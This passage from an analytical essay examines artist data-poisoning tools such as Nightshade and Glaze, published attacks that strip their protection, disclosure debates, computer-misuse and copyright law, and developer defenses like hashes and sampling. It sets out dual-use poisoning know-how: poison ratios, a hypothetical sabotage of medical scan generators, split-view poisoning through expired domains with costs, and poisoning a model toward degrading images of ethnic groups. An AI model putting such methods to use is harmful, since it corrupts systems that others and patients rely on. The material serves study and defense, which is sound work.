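If the companies heard only then, the notice had little practical use. Even if they heard earlier, they had no patch to prepare. The most useful warning may have been the first version of the paper, which was public three months before artists could download the program and so gave every developer time to get ready.

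Warning companies about a poisoning tool also helps to deter them, a purpose that disclosing a software flaw doesn't have. Nightshade can't give a company a reason to license pictures or respect artists' opt-outs if the company has never heard of it. If the company trains on poisoned pictures and doesn't know why its model produces cats when asked for dogs, the artists have damaged the model without deterring anyone. The Chicago group therefore had good reason to publicize what Nightshade does, whether or not it owed the companies a warning.

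The list of companies is also short. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI as firms that keep training public models on their own new data, but they don't mention warning any of them. Companies like these are most at risk, since 100 poison images do far more harm in a small update than in a huge base dataset. They also resemble the companies the tool is meant to deter. Shan and colleagues write that larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, while smaller ones have no incentive to.

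A private warning needs a recipient, and it would be impossible to warn everyone who fine-tunes a public model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a researcher collected the names of nonexistent software packages that language models recommend. An attacker could register those names and fill the packages with malicious code. The researcher sent the list to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, but the security mailbox of npm, its counterpart for JavaScript, no longer accepted outside reports. Developers of image generators are a much larger and more scattered group than two registries, so a public announcement with a release date and some sample images would probably do more good than private letters to four large companies.

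### The dispute over Glaze

People who attack protection tools have mostly notified the tools' developers. Spawning, the startup behind Kudurru, shared its test results with Glaze's developers, and the makers of each scheme defeated in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* also received notice. The dispute is about access to code, waiting for a fix, and whether anyone should release a protection that others will probably break.

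The developers of IMPRESS, the first published method for removing Glaze, gave the Chicago group their code and discussed the attack with it before publishing in 2023. They had mostly tested IMPRESS on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles image generators already know. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on pictures by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, and the resulting imitations had many visible defects. Two artists are a small sample, but without the code the Chicago group would have had to write its own version of the attack and could not have been sure the test was fair.

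Outsiders who wanted to test Glaze did not get the same access. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that Glaze's developers were "unable to share" its code, so the researchers ran the Windows program without being able to inspect it. The developers did share the script they had used to fine-tune models in their own tests.

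The script helped to explain an unexpected result. Hönig and colleagues had instead used a popular public script to fine-tune a model on protected pictures, and had not tried to remove the protection. Online workers compared the model's imitations with imitations based on unprotected pictures. If Glaze had no effect, the workers would choose the imitation from protected pictures half the time. They chose it 30% of the time, while the original Glaze results implied 10% at most. Small differences between the two scripts were enough to weaken the protection.

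With noisy upscaling, the typical figure rose to about 40%. It was nearly the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), which answers the main objection to IMPRESS. The tests covered ten artists, and the judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools.

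Before publication, Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of the affected tools, including a draft for the Chicago group to check for errors, but they did not wait for a fix. Carlini, a co-author, explained the decision the same month. He argued that once an artist posts a protected picture, a copyist can download it and wait for someone to break the protection. A new version of Glaze can't help that picture, and delaying publication would lead more artists to post work with protection that doesn't work.

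Carlini's post also replied to Ben Zhao, who had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini thought Zhao was accusing him of not caring about improving security. The Glaze Project was much friendlier in its official response. It thanked the researchers for rigorous testing and for "responsibly disclosing" the attack, confirmed some of their findings, and announced Glaze 2.1 for download the same day.

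The notice gave the Chicago group time to prepare an update without delaying the warning to artists for long, but it left open how well the update worked. Hönig and colleagues write that version 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they described, while the Chicago group calls its changes "short term tweaks" that provide stronger protection than before.

Carlini's argument for speed is strong, but it omits that publication also tells copyists which method works, including some who would never have found out for themselves. Hönig and colleagues reply that noisy upscaling uses only standard tools that existed before Glaze, so unskilled copyists could have used it from the beginning. But they would first have had to find it among many methods that don't work. A delay would have kept some of them from copying old pictures for a few more weeks, while some artists posted new pictures with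 a broken protection. Since the old pictures would be exposed eventually anyway, the risk to new ones seems a better basis for deciding when to publish.

### Is weak protection worse than none?

The Chicago group reads Hönig and colleagues as saying that nobody should release a protective tool that others may later break, because imperfect protection is worse than none. The group disagrees, arguing that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes and people are still better off with them. Artists are losing work to imitators now, and the group says most of them understand that the struggle is ongoing and will treat their pictures again when a new version of the tool comes out.

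Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim in the paper itself, that an insecure tool may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept back. This could leave them worse off than if they had been cautious and used no protection. The harm therefore depends on whether the tool changes what artists publish. Glaze does little harm to an illustrator who has to post a full portfolio to find clients, apart from taking some computing time and leaving some visible marks. But an illustrator who would otherwise have posted only five pictures, too few for anyone to copy her style well, might post 50 because she trusts Glaze, and a copyist could use all 50 if the protection failed.

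The comparison with a virus scanner is also weaker than it looks. An updated scanner protects the computer that the old one failed to protect, but an updated Glaze protects only new copies of a picture, and old copies may still be in a web archive or on a copyist's disk.

Treating every picture again also takes a long time. Spawning estimated in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that its partners would need nearly 3,000 years to treat their tens of millions of pictures on one machine, and they would have to repeat the work for each new version of Glaze. A single artist with 200 pictures has a much smaller job. Spawning has an interest in this dispute because it runs an opt-out service. Carlini and the Chicago group had interests too, since he worked at Google DeepMind, part of a company that trains image generators, and the group was defending its own program. These interests matter less where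 the two sides confirmed each other's results, as they partly did for noisy upscaling.

The objection is weaker against Nightshade, which isn't meant to prevent imitation. An artist who trusts Nightshade too much may waste time using it without deterring anyone, but that trust is less likely to lead them to post extra work.

All of this favors letting outsiders test a tool before artists rely on it. The toolmakers could share the source code under an agreement that lets testers publish unfavorable results. Testers who tried a few common fine-tuning scripts might have found Glaze's weakness before its first public release. Testing Nightshade would take more computing, because testers would have to poison models and not just imitate styles, but they could use a small model that takes little computing to train.

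### LightShed's code

The LightShed researchers published their paper but share the code only for research and by email request. Their project page, which states these terms, gives no reason for them. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that they published the work because they had to let artists know about the risk, and that she hoped to work with others on better protection.

Two reasons could justify the limit. LightShed removes protection as well as detecting it, so releasing the code would let someone copying an artist's work strip the protection from the pictures without special skill. It would also let the Chicago group, or anyone else writing a poisoning tool, test new perturbations against LightShed until one evaded it.

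The restriction mostly affects people with few resources. A large AI company can build a similar detector from the paper. A hobbyist probably can't, and neither can a small studio that unknowingly bought a poisoned dataset and wants to remove the poisoned pictures. The restriction therefore helps artists by slowing down individual copyists, but it does little to stop the companies that Nightshade is meant to deter.

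From a developer's point of view, the result is the reverse of what the malware researchers did in *Whetstones*, because the code for making Nightshade images is public and the code for detecting them is not. The LightShed team could have released only the part of its program that detects treated pictures. A detector alone would help developers who want to respect an artist's wishes. But a programmer could turn the detector into a cleaner with one subtraction, unless it ran on a server that returned only a yes or no.

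### What secrecy can delay

There is good evidence that published details help attackers. Glaze's developers reported in their paper that an upscaling attack they tested didn't work. Hönig and colleagues changed one step of that attack to create noisy upscaling. Access to code matters too, as the Chicago group showed when its copy of noisy upscaling was weaker than the original. If closed source delays an attacker by six months, artists have that much longer to sell their work without being imitated.

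But attackers may not need the source code, as noisy upscaling and LightShed showed. Foerster and colleagues write that LightShed exploits the "wide availability" of protection tools. Nightshade has to be widely available because its deterrent effect depends on many artists using it. Keeping the source closed therefore slows down people who want to change the tool much more than people who want to defeat it.

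Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's design can be public because each user has a secret key. Neither Chicago program is known to have anything comparable, and someone who learns to recognize the output of one copy of Nightshade can recognize everyone's. Toolmakers could try to give each artist a secret setting that changes the pattern, but this would help only if a detector trained on some settings failed on others. That seems less likely given that one LightShed model recognizes the output of several different tools.

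Publishing an attack is easier to justify when the owner of the vulnerable system can fix the flaw. *XOXO* (2025), which describes an attack on AI coding assistants, says that the flaw was reported to GitHub first and that GitHub has probably fixed it since. It argues for publishing anyway because nobody can design a defense without knowing how the attack works. Defending against Nightshade also requires knowing how it works, but a better defense for developers weakens the deterrent for artists. Toolmakers can't give outsiders everything they need to test the deterrent without also helping them defeat it.

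Zhao told Scientific American that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game." If so, keeping a method secret only delays countermeasures, and toolmakers should weigh that delay against the weaknesses that outside testers would find if the method were published.

### People with no work to protect

Shan and colleagues describe the Nightshade attack as feasible for typical internet users, and those users could target words they have no claim to. The researchers suggest that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies to poison "mermaid". Disney would own the pictures it poisoned, but it doesn't own the idea of a mermaid, and everyone who asked the poisoned model for one would get something else.

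A saboteur could do more serious harm. Suppose a company is training a generator to produce artificial chest scans, which hospitals will use to train diagnostic software. A competitor adds poisoned scans of a rare disease to a shared collection, so that the generator draws healthy lungs when someone asks for the disease. If the 2% ratio from the Nightshade experiments applied, the competitor would need about ten poisoned scans for a disease with 500 clean ones. The company may have had permission to use every scan, and the attack would ultimately harm patients.

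This case is hypothetical. Shan and colleagues tested everyday objects and art styles, and the encoder in a generator made for scans may respond differently to the perturbation. Medical developers also tend to know where their data comes from, so the competitor would first have to become a trusted contributor.

But clean-label poison would help a saboteur with access to such a collection more than it would help someone posting on the open web. A radiologist reviewing the data would notice a healthy lung labelled as diseased, so plain mislabelling would fail. A poisoned scan still shows the disease named in its caption, so it could pass the same review.

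It is less clear how much the release of Nightshade adds to this danger. A competitor with its own machine learning staff could build a tool from the paper. An unskilled vandal needs the app, which is poorly suited to sabotage because it doesn't let the user choose the false concept. The public research code is more useful to anyone planning a particular kind of harm, but far fewer people can use it. A license that forbids such uses would prevent little harm, because a saboteur who posts pictures anonymously has no reason to obey it.

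Someone could also poison a model so that it produces degrading pictures when prompted with the name of an ethnic group. Developers who test the model only on objects and styles might not notice the problem before their customers do.

Withholding Nightshade would not have removed these risks, since plain mislabelled pictures already poison models whose developers check their data poorly. The misuse argument is a better reason to limit what the released code can do than to withhold it. The Chicago group could have published research code with a short built-in list of harmless pairs, such as dogs and cats. A skilled programmer could add others, but would have to do that work without the group's help.

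The argument also supports wider access to detectors. A saboteur who uses a public tool leaves that tool's pattern in every picture, and a medical company with a copy of LightShed could look for it. Under the current terms, a university hospital might get the code for a research project, but a company checking its commercial data apparently would not.

### Withdrawing a tool

If a poisoning tool did serious harm, its makers would have trouble withdrawing it unless it ran as a hosted service, which they could shut down at once. They could stop offering a program for download, but hundreds of thousands of people might already have copies. Publications are no easier to withdraw. The latest version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* omits every package name that an attacker could register, but earlier versions included a table of ten such names and a few other examples.

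Even a complete withdrawal of the tool would leave the poisoned pictures online, but its makers could prepare in advance to help developers find them. The tool could add a second faint mark to each picture, which only someone with a secret key could detect. If people began to use the tool for sabotage, the makers would publish the key, and developers could remove every marked picture from their data. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, since everyone could know about the mark as long as the key stayed secret.

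Such a mark would have to survive cropping and compression, and the tool's source code would have to stay closed, because a programmer with the code could delete the step that adds the mark. Artists would also have to trust the makers not to lose the key or sell it to an AI company. If the key came out, developers could recognize the marked pictures and leave them out of training. That would do little harm to artists who mainly want their pictures left out, but those who want to punish companies for training on their work would no longer be able to. For Nightshade, LightShed already does much of what a published key would do, but the LightShed researchers decide who may use it.

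## Whether poisoning one's own images is justified and lawful

An artist who runs Nightshade on her own picture alters nothing that belongs to anyone else. Any damage happens on a developer's computer, and only if the developer downloads the picture and trains on it. This fact is the basis of the main moral defense of poisoning, and it also makes laws against computer misuse hard to apply.

### Self-defense

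According to The Week, Ben Zhao compared using Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024), an article from a law journal, also presents the two Chicago programs as self-defense. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An artist may alter her own pictures as she likes.
2. The alteration doesn't harm people who only look at them.
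3. It harms a developer only if the developer trains on them without permission.
4. People who take something without permission have no right to find it in good condition.

Hardly anyone disputes an artist's right to alter her own work. A large watermark can spoil a picture for training, as Nightshade can, and nobody calls watermarking an attack. But a developer can see a watermark and leave the picture out, whereas Nightshade is designed to go unnoticed.

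The weak point is the claim about permission, because some developers don't need permission to copy images. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them by computer, and owners can't opt out. In 2024 a court in Hamburg applied the German version of this rule when it rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, which had downloaded his picture while building its dataset. In a case like that, poisoning the picture would affect someone who was entitled to copy it.

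The artist can reply that a right to copy her picture doesn't guarantee that the picture will be useful. This is a good answer if the picture is blurry or badly captioned, but a weaker one if she altered it to look normal and make the copier's work fail.

A public dataset also has many users. A university team might use one to study stereotypes in generated pictures, and would have less money than a company to find the fault or retrain its model. The artist could point out that the developers of Stable Diffusion trained a commercial product on LAION's research data. This is a reason to blame those developers, and perhaps LAION, but not the university team.

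The people who use the finished model are even further removed from any wrongdoing. Someone who pays for an image generator, asks for a dog and gets a cat has taken nothing from the artist. Self-defense normally justifies harm to an attacker and, at most, minor harm to bystanders. A wrong picture is usually a minor harm, since the user can see the mistake. The developer also shares the blame for selling a model trained on pictures it hadn't checked. The self-defense argument is therefore much stronger for poisoning that affects pictures of dogs or art styles than it would be for poisoning that affects medical scans.

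Other defenses do less harm to bystanders. T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a solution to an intrusion on artists' moral rights, and compares it to make-up patterns that stop surveillance systems from identifying the wearer. But the make-up protects only the wearer and leaves the system working normally for everyone else, which makes it more like Glaze than Nightshade. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online conflict over generative AI, mentions "tarpits" such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, which feed crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. These mainly burden whoever runs the crawler.

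Nightshade also may not defend the person who uses it. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that disrupting a large model takes millions of poisoned images, so an artist who acts alone does no meaningful damage and gets no benefit. That estimate is too high for attacks on a single concept or a small update, but the argument is right about large base models. It weakens both the case for self-defense and the moral objection, because an image that has no effect on the model can't protect the artist or harm bystanders. Nightshade only becomes useful when many artists use it, and by then its purpose is to influence what developers do in general.

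### Deterrence

Nightshade's makers say they aim to push developers towards licensing, not to break models. This can work only if poison costs developers more than licensing would, and if avoiding the poison is not cheaper than licensing.

The first Stable Diffusion suggests how hard that is. Training it cost about $600,000, while licensing 600 million pictures at one cent each would cost $6 million. Poison would have to force ten complete retrainings before licensing became cheaper. The largest models now cost more to train, and a ruined model also means lost sales, so the gap may be smaller. But a developer can also filter out treated pictures, which costs far less than either retraining or licensing. Filtering would satisfy artists who want to be left out, but not those who want to be paid.

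Small companies are easier to deter. At the same price, licensing 100,000 pictures for an update would cost $1,000, and a failed update could easily waste more than that in staff time.

Even if deterrence works, the stated aim of Nightshade's makers doesn't settle whether poisoning images is justified. Someone who threatens damage can still decide not to cause it, but an artist who has posted a treated picture can't stop it from affecting any developer who trains on it, including one who has never heard of Nightshade. The damage is how the deterrent works, so it is hard to excuse as an unwanted side effect.

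### Civil disobedience

Tanner, Vered and Cadman (2026), researchers at Monash University in Australia, defend poisoning as a form of protest in *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* The Conversation published the article in April, and Stuff reprinted it.

They start from the view that breaking the law can be justified when practices the law permits cause serious injustice. They suggest that AI companies may be operating with state approval in ways that affect people's rights, including those to privacy, copyright and secure work. If so, poisoning intended to prevent such harms "may constitute ethical civil disobedience", even if it is illegal. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

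*Data Poisoning as Resistance*, a set of seminar slides (Schöttner, 2026), cites a survey in which 97% of artists expected AI to reduce some artists' job security and 88% expected it to discourage new students from studying art.

But Rawls also set conditions for civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change laws or government policies. People who practice it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they still respect the law in general and are trying to persuade their fellow citizens.

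The Glaze Project's user guide for Nightshade, by contrast, advises artists not to mark their treated pictures as "Nightshaded" on social media or in online galleries. It warns that if they do, developers will easily identify the pictures and filter them out, and the poison will almost certainly fail.

This advice also makes the other two arguments harder to defend. If the purpose were only to keep a picture out of training, a label that led developers to filter it out would achieve that. The advice makes sense only if the purpose includes damaging models, or at least creating a risk of damage that developers can't avoid by reading labels.

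Secrecy can reasonably be defended as part of a deterrent. Developers who know that some pictures are poisoned, but not which ones, have to be wary of all of them. Plainclothes ticket inspectors work similarly, because passengers who can't tell who is an inspector have a reason to buy a ticket on every train. This requires publicizing the tool without disclosing which pictures are poisoned, as the Chicago group has chosen to do.

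Civil disobedience in Rawls's sense requires more than that. Rosa Parks, whom Tanner and colleagues give as an example, refused to give up her seat in full view of a bus driver, and the police arrested her. Their other examples include hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. This sabotage has the same problem as Nightshade, because the guests who got salt in their coffee hadn't mistreated the workers. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

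An artist could come closer to Rawls's standard by announcing under her own name that her gallery contains poisoned pictures, without saying which ones. Developers could then skip the whole gallery, and she would lose nothing if she wanted her work left out of training data.

Secret resistance may also be justified without being civil disobedience. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas defends some covert lawbreaking, such as helping people escape from slavery. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind, write more broadly of "technologies of resistance" that restore control to people whose data others collect. On either view, openness matters less, and it matters more how serious the injustice is and whether the resistance has any effect. In *AI poisoning* (2026), a Polish blog post responding to the Conversation article, Wilkowski doubts that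 poisoning has any effect, because each artist has to know about the tools and apply them herself, while AI companies can update their defenses.

All of this assumes that poisoning breaks a law. If it doesn't, an artist who posts a treated picture is protesting lawfully, which needs much less justification.

### US law

Two provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, could matter here. One covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access they have. The other, quoted in Open Casebook's *CFAA and Web Scraping*, covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization.

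The first provision requires access, and the artist never accesses the developer's computer. The developer's crawler visits her page, and that visit probably isn't unauthorized. According to the law firm Proskauer, a ruling in the hiQ case found that the phrase "without authorization" does not apply to public websites.

The damage provision requires no access, so it is the greater risk. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, conclude that a poisoning attack likely violates this provision. But they are considering a customer who corrupts a commercial system by feeding it bad examples through its own feedback channel. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to make racist remarks from its users within 24 hours of its release. Unlike those users, who sent material directly to Microsoft's system, an artist posts a picture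 on her own page and waits for a developer to collect it.

This makes transmission harder to establish. A picture counts as information, but it reaches the developer only because the developer's crawler requests it. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* suggests that a developer would probably compare Nightshade to knowingly sharing a computer virus. Someone who leaves an infected file on a website also waits for others to download it, so waiting may not be a complete defense. Unlike an infected file, though, a Nightshade picture does no damage when someone opens it, only when someone decides to train a model on it.

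It is also uncertain whether poisoning causes "damage" under the CFAA, which defines the term as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, think poisoning could plausibly qualify. They discuss an attack on a health dataset that changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. They are less sure about systems with open-ended purposes, and ask when a harmless input becomes malicious and when a model counts as damaged. An image generator that nearly always draws a cat when asked for a dog seems damaged by any standard, but one that draws dragons slightly worse than before may not count as damaged.

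Even clear damage would be hard to trace to one person. If 100 poisoned pictures ruined a model's ability to depict a concept and an artist posted five of them, the model might have failed in the same way without hers. A prosecutor would have to show that her pictures made a difference or that she acted together with the people who posted the rest.

Intent may be the easiest element to prove. The user guide says that putting the right word near the picture helps to "further confuse the model being trained". An artist who followed this advice couldn't easily claim she didn't know what the program was for, though she could still say she hoped nobody would train on the picture.

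Not everyone who poisons their own pages could use that defense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* puts the cost of poisoning LAION-400M by buying expired web domains at about $60. The buyer would own those pages but have little reason to want them except to poison training data.

Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, which *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes as broader than the CFAA and likely to apply to many AI attacks that cause financial losses. But wire fraud involves a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and an artist who wants developers to leave her pictures alone isn't trying to get anything from them. The paper also quotes a 2022 policy under which federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. That policy would help researchers who test poison, but probably not artists who use it as a deterrent.

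### UK and EU law

British law requires less proof of harm. Under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offense by doing something to a computer that they know is unauthorized, if they intend to impair a program or the reliability of data or are reckless about whether they will. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that any impairment occurred. The person needn't have had a particular computer in mind, so an artist couldn't defend herself by saying she didn't know who would scrape her page. The maximum sentence is ten years.

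The hard part for a prosecutor is showing that the artist did something unauthorized. She is entitled to post pictures on her own website, and the developer chose to download them and train on them. The prosecutor could reply that developers consent to receive ordinary pictures, not pictures designed to corrupt a model. English judges accepted similar reasoning in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. They held that a company's consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. Lennon's case differs from the artist's, though, because he chose his target and sent the messages himself.

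If posting poisoned images were an offense, people who distribute poisoning tools could be at legal risk too. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, lists a separate offense of making or supplying articles for use in computer misuse.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize damaging or altering data on an information system, and seriously hindering a system by entering, transmitting or altering data. The requirement covers only acts that are intentional and "without right", and member states may exempt minor cases. Neither offense requires illegal access, which the directive treats as a separate offense.

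The main obstacle to applying the directive is proving damage. The developer's computers keep running normally during training, so it would be hard to show that a poisoned picture seriously hindered them. The picture also adds to the developer's dataset without changing the data already there. The model's weights do change, but the developer's own training program changes them. National laws implement the directive differently, so the answer could differ between member states.

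### Contracts and platform terms

Tanner and colleagues write that interfering with an AI model would likely breach the AI company's terms of service. But an artist who has never used the company's products hasn't agreed to those terms, and putting a picture on her own website doesn't create a contract with whoever scrapes it.

An artist has agreed to the terms of any site where she posts her work. These terms often forbid users from interfering with the service, but a treated picture loads and displays like any other. A breach would be easier to show if the host trained models on its users' uploads and its terms allowed this. The artist would then have sabotaged training she had permitted, so the self-defense argument would fail too. By contrast, the art platform Cara has built Glaze into its site, according to Brown Political Review.

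The clearest breach would be selling poisoned pictures. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises companies that buy AI systems to ask for warranties about the integrity of the data. An artist who gave a similar promise and then delivered Nightshade images would have broken it, and the buyer could sue her without relying on computer-misuse law.

### No case so far

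There appears to be no public record of a prosecution or lawsuit against anyone for posting Nightshade images. HubSpot also says there is no direct legal precedent, so any claim about how these laws apply to such images is a prediction of how courts would rule.

Developers have good reasons not to bring the first case. They would have to admit to downloading the artist's pictures and training on them, and perhaps let her lawyers examine the rest of their training data. She could then sue them for copyright infringement. They would also have to prove that her pictures caused the fault, and the damages would rarely cover the legal fees.

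### Is it legal to remove the protection?

A developer who uses a program like LightShed to clean a treated picture may also have legal problems. Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works.

In their 2023 response to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues argued that applying Glaze likely counts as both an explicit opt-out and a measure to control access. They said it was an open question whether section 1201 applies to Glaze and to attempts to defeat it.

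Glaze doesn't control access in the ordinary sense. Under section 1201, an access control must require some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Anyone can open a picture treated with Glaze without a password or special program. Glaze affects what a model learns from the picture after someone has gained access to it. Nightshade fits this definition even less well, because it is meant to damage the model.

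Section 1201 also covers measures that protect an owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to make copies. It bans trafficking in tools that defeat these measures, but not the act of defeating them. If Glaze qualified, people who distribute a program for removing it would be at greater legal risk than those who use one. But Glaze doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, and copyright doesn't protect an artist's general style, which Glaze is meant to defend.

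Artists may have a better argument in Europe. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects technological measures designed to prevent or restrict uses that the owner hasn't authorized, and its examples include encryption, scrambling and "other transformation of the work". A perturbation transforms the image to prevent an unauthorized use. But the directive requires the measure to achieve its protection objective, and a developer could cite the published attacks on Glaze and Nightshade to argue that those tools don't.

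Section 1202 of US copyright law separately prohibits removing copyright management information, such as the artist's name or the terms for using a picture. A perturbation from Glaze or Nightshade contains neither, so removing it alone probably doesn't break this rule. Cleaning an image could break the rule if it also erased a signature or "no AI training" metadata. The artist would have to show that the developer removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would enable or conceal infringement.

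Toolmakers could strengthen the artist's position by encoding her name and a ban on training in the perturbation itself. Anyone who removed the poison would then also remove copyright management information. But developers would need a way to read the message, which would also let them filter out the picture, an outcome the user guide tells artists to avoid.

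## What developers must do to protect training data

The developer decides whether to train on a poisoned picture, however the law treats the artist who posted it. That decision involves two separate questions, lawful sourcing and data integrity. Lawful sourcing concerns whether the developer may use the picture, which depends on copyright, licenses and opt-outs. Data integrity concerns whether the picture is what it is claimed to be and whether anyone has altered it.

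Whether a developer has permission to use an image and whether the image is poisoned are separate questions. An illustrator can license a picture to a developer and deliver a version treated with Nightshade, while a photograph that a developer scraped against the owner's wishes may not be poisoned at all.

Even the definition of integrity is hard to apply to Nightshade. A treated picture on the artist's own site comes from the person who made it, has a truthful caption, and hasn't changed since she posted it, so it passes any check of its origin. It lacks integrity only because an image generator encodes it as something other than what it shows. Developers therefore need to check the content of pictures as well as their origin.

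### When a web address changes its content

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what can go wrong after a dataset like LAION's lists a picture's address but before a developer downloads the picture. In an attack they call split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain name and puts new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the dataset's captions, so they look for addresses whose captions already contain the word they want to corrupt.

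The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which expired ones were for sale. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 204,000, for $1,000. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, domains holding 0.1% of its images had already expired and were on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

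To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Controlling 204,000 images would let an attacker do less damage to an image generator than it might seem, because the captions cover every subject. If dragons are as common in those captions as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 would mention a dragon. The 2% ratio from the Nightshade experiments suggests that corrupting "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on LAION-400M would take about 8,500 poisoned images. An attacker with that goal would do better to look for expired fantasy art sites than to buy the cheapest domains.

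Narrower attacks need fewer pictures. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the false label they wanted 60% of the time. Developers use CLIP models to check captions, so an attacker could also target this check.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only match was a domain reseller that served an advertisement for every request. They found no matches in LAION-400M. But they last downloaded that dataset in August 2022, more than a year before Nightshade's release, so the search provides little evidence about the years since.

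### What a stored hash can catch

The defense that Carlini and colleagues recommend is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the exact contents of a file. The dataset's maintainer calculates the code for each picture $x_i$ and publishes it with the address:

$$h_i=H(x_i)$$

Later, a developer downloads whatever file is at that address, $x_i'$, and keeps it only if $H(x_i')=h_i$. With SHA-256, the hash function they suggest, changing a single pixel in the stored file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

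Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish such hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check stops split-view poisoning and also detects when an artist replaces an old picture with a treated copy at the same address.

Comparing hashes can't catch a picture that somebody poisoned before the maintainer calculated its hash. Suppose an artist posts a Nightshade picture in March, and a maintainer adds it to a dataset in June and calculates the hash from the poisoned file. A developer who downloads the picture in September gets the same file, so the hashes match even though the picture is poisoned.

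The gap can also occur after a dataset is released, as it did with LAION-400M. Nobody saved the original files, so the maintainers must have calculated the hashes from a later download. By April 2022, five months after the release, about 175 million of the images had changed.

Nearly all such changes are harmless. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and a hash check rejects these along with any poisoned ones. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A developer who enforced the hashes would discard 62% of the pictures still available, in a dataset where the researchers had found no attack.

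A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same or a similar code, so it would keep most of the resized ones. But attackers can design pictures to get past it, and Nightshade is already designed to make its pictures look unchanged. Developers who can afford the storage, which is several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, are better off downloading a dataset once and reusing the files.

### Controls before and after training

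The most detailed official advice on these controls is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording provenance, which for a picture would mean its web address, the time of download, its hash, its caption and who or what wrote the caption. These records limit how much a developer has to clean up, though they don't stop anyone from posting poisoned pictures. If a detector flags one picture from a portfolio site, the developer can find every other picture it downloaded from the same account.

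The agencies also suggest keeping these records in a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving a trace. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database and cancel the run if the check fails. This protects against an intruder or employee who swaps pictures after the developer has stored them, but not against pictures that were already poisoned when they arrived.

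Content credentials have the same limit. They are signed metadata that record who made a picture and how it was edited. An artist could attach valid credentials to a picture she had poisoned with Nightshade, because she did make it.

For pictures that arrive poisoned, the developer has to inspect the content. If a share $p$ of the pictures is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

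$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If an update of 100,000 pictures contained 100 poisoned ones, an inspector would need to sample about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture. If 12,500 poisoned dragon pictures were spread among 600 million, the sample would have to be about 144,000. Sampling only pictures whose captions mention dragons would reduce the sample to about 75, if all the poisoned captions mention dragons. The developer doesn't know in advance that dragons are the target, but could take a small sample for each of the concepts that matter most to customers.

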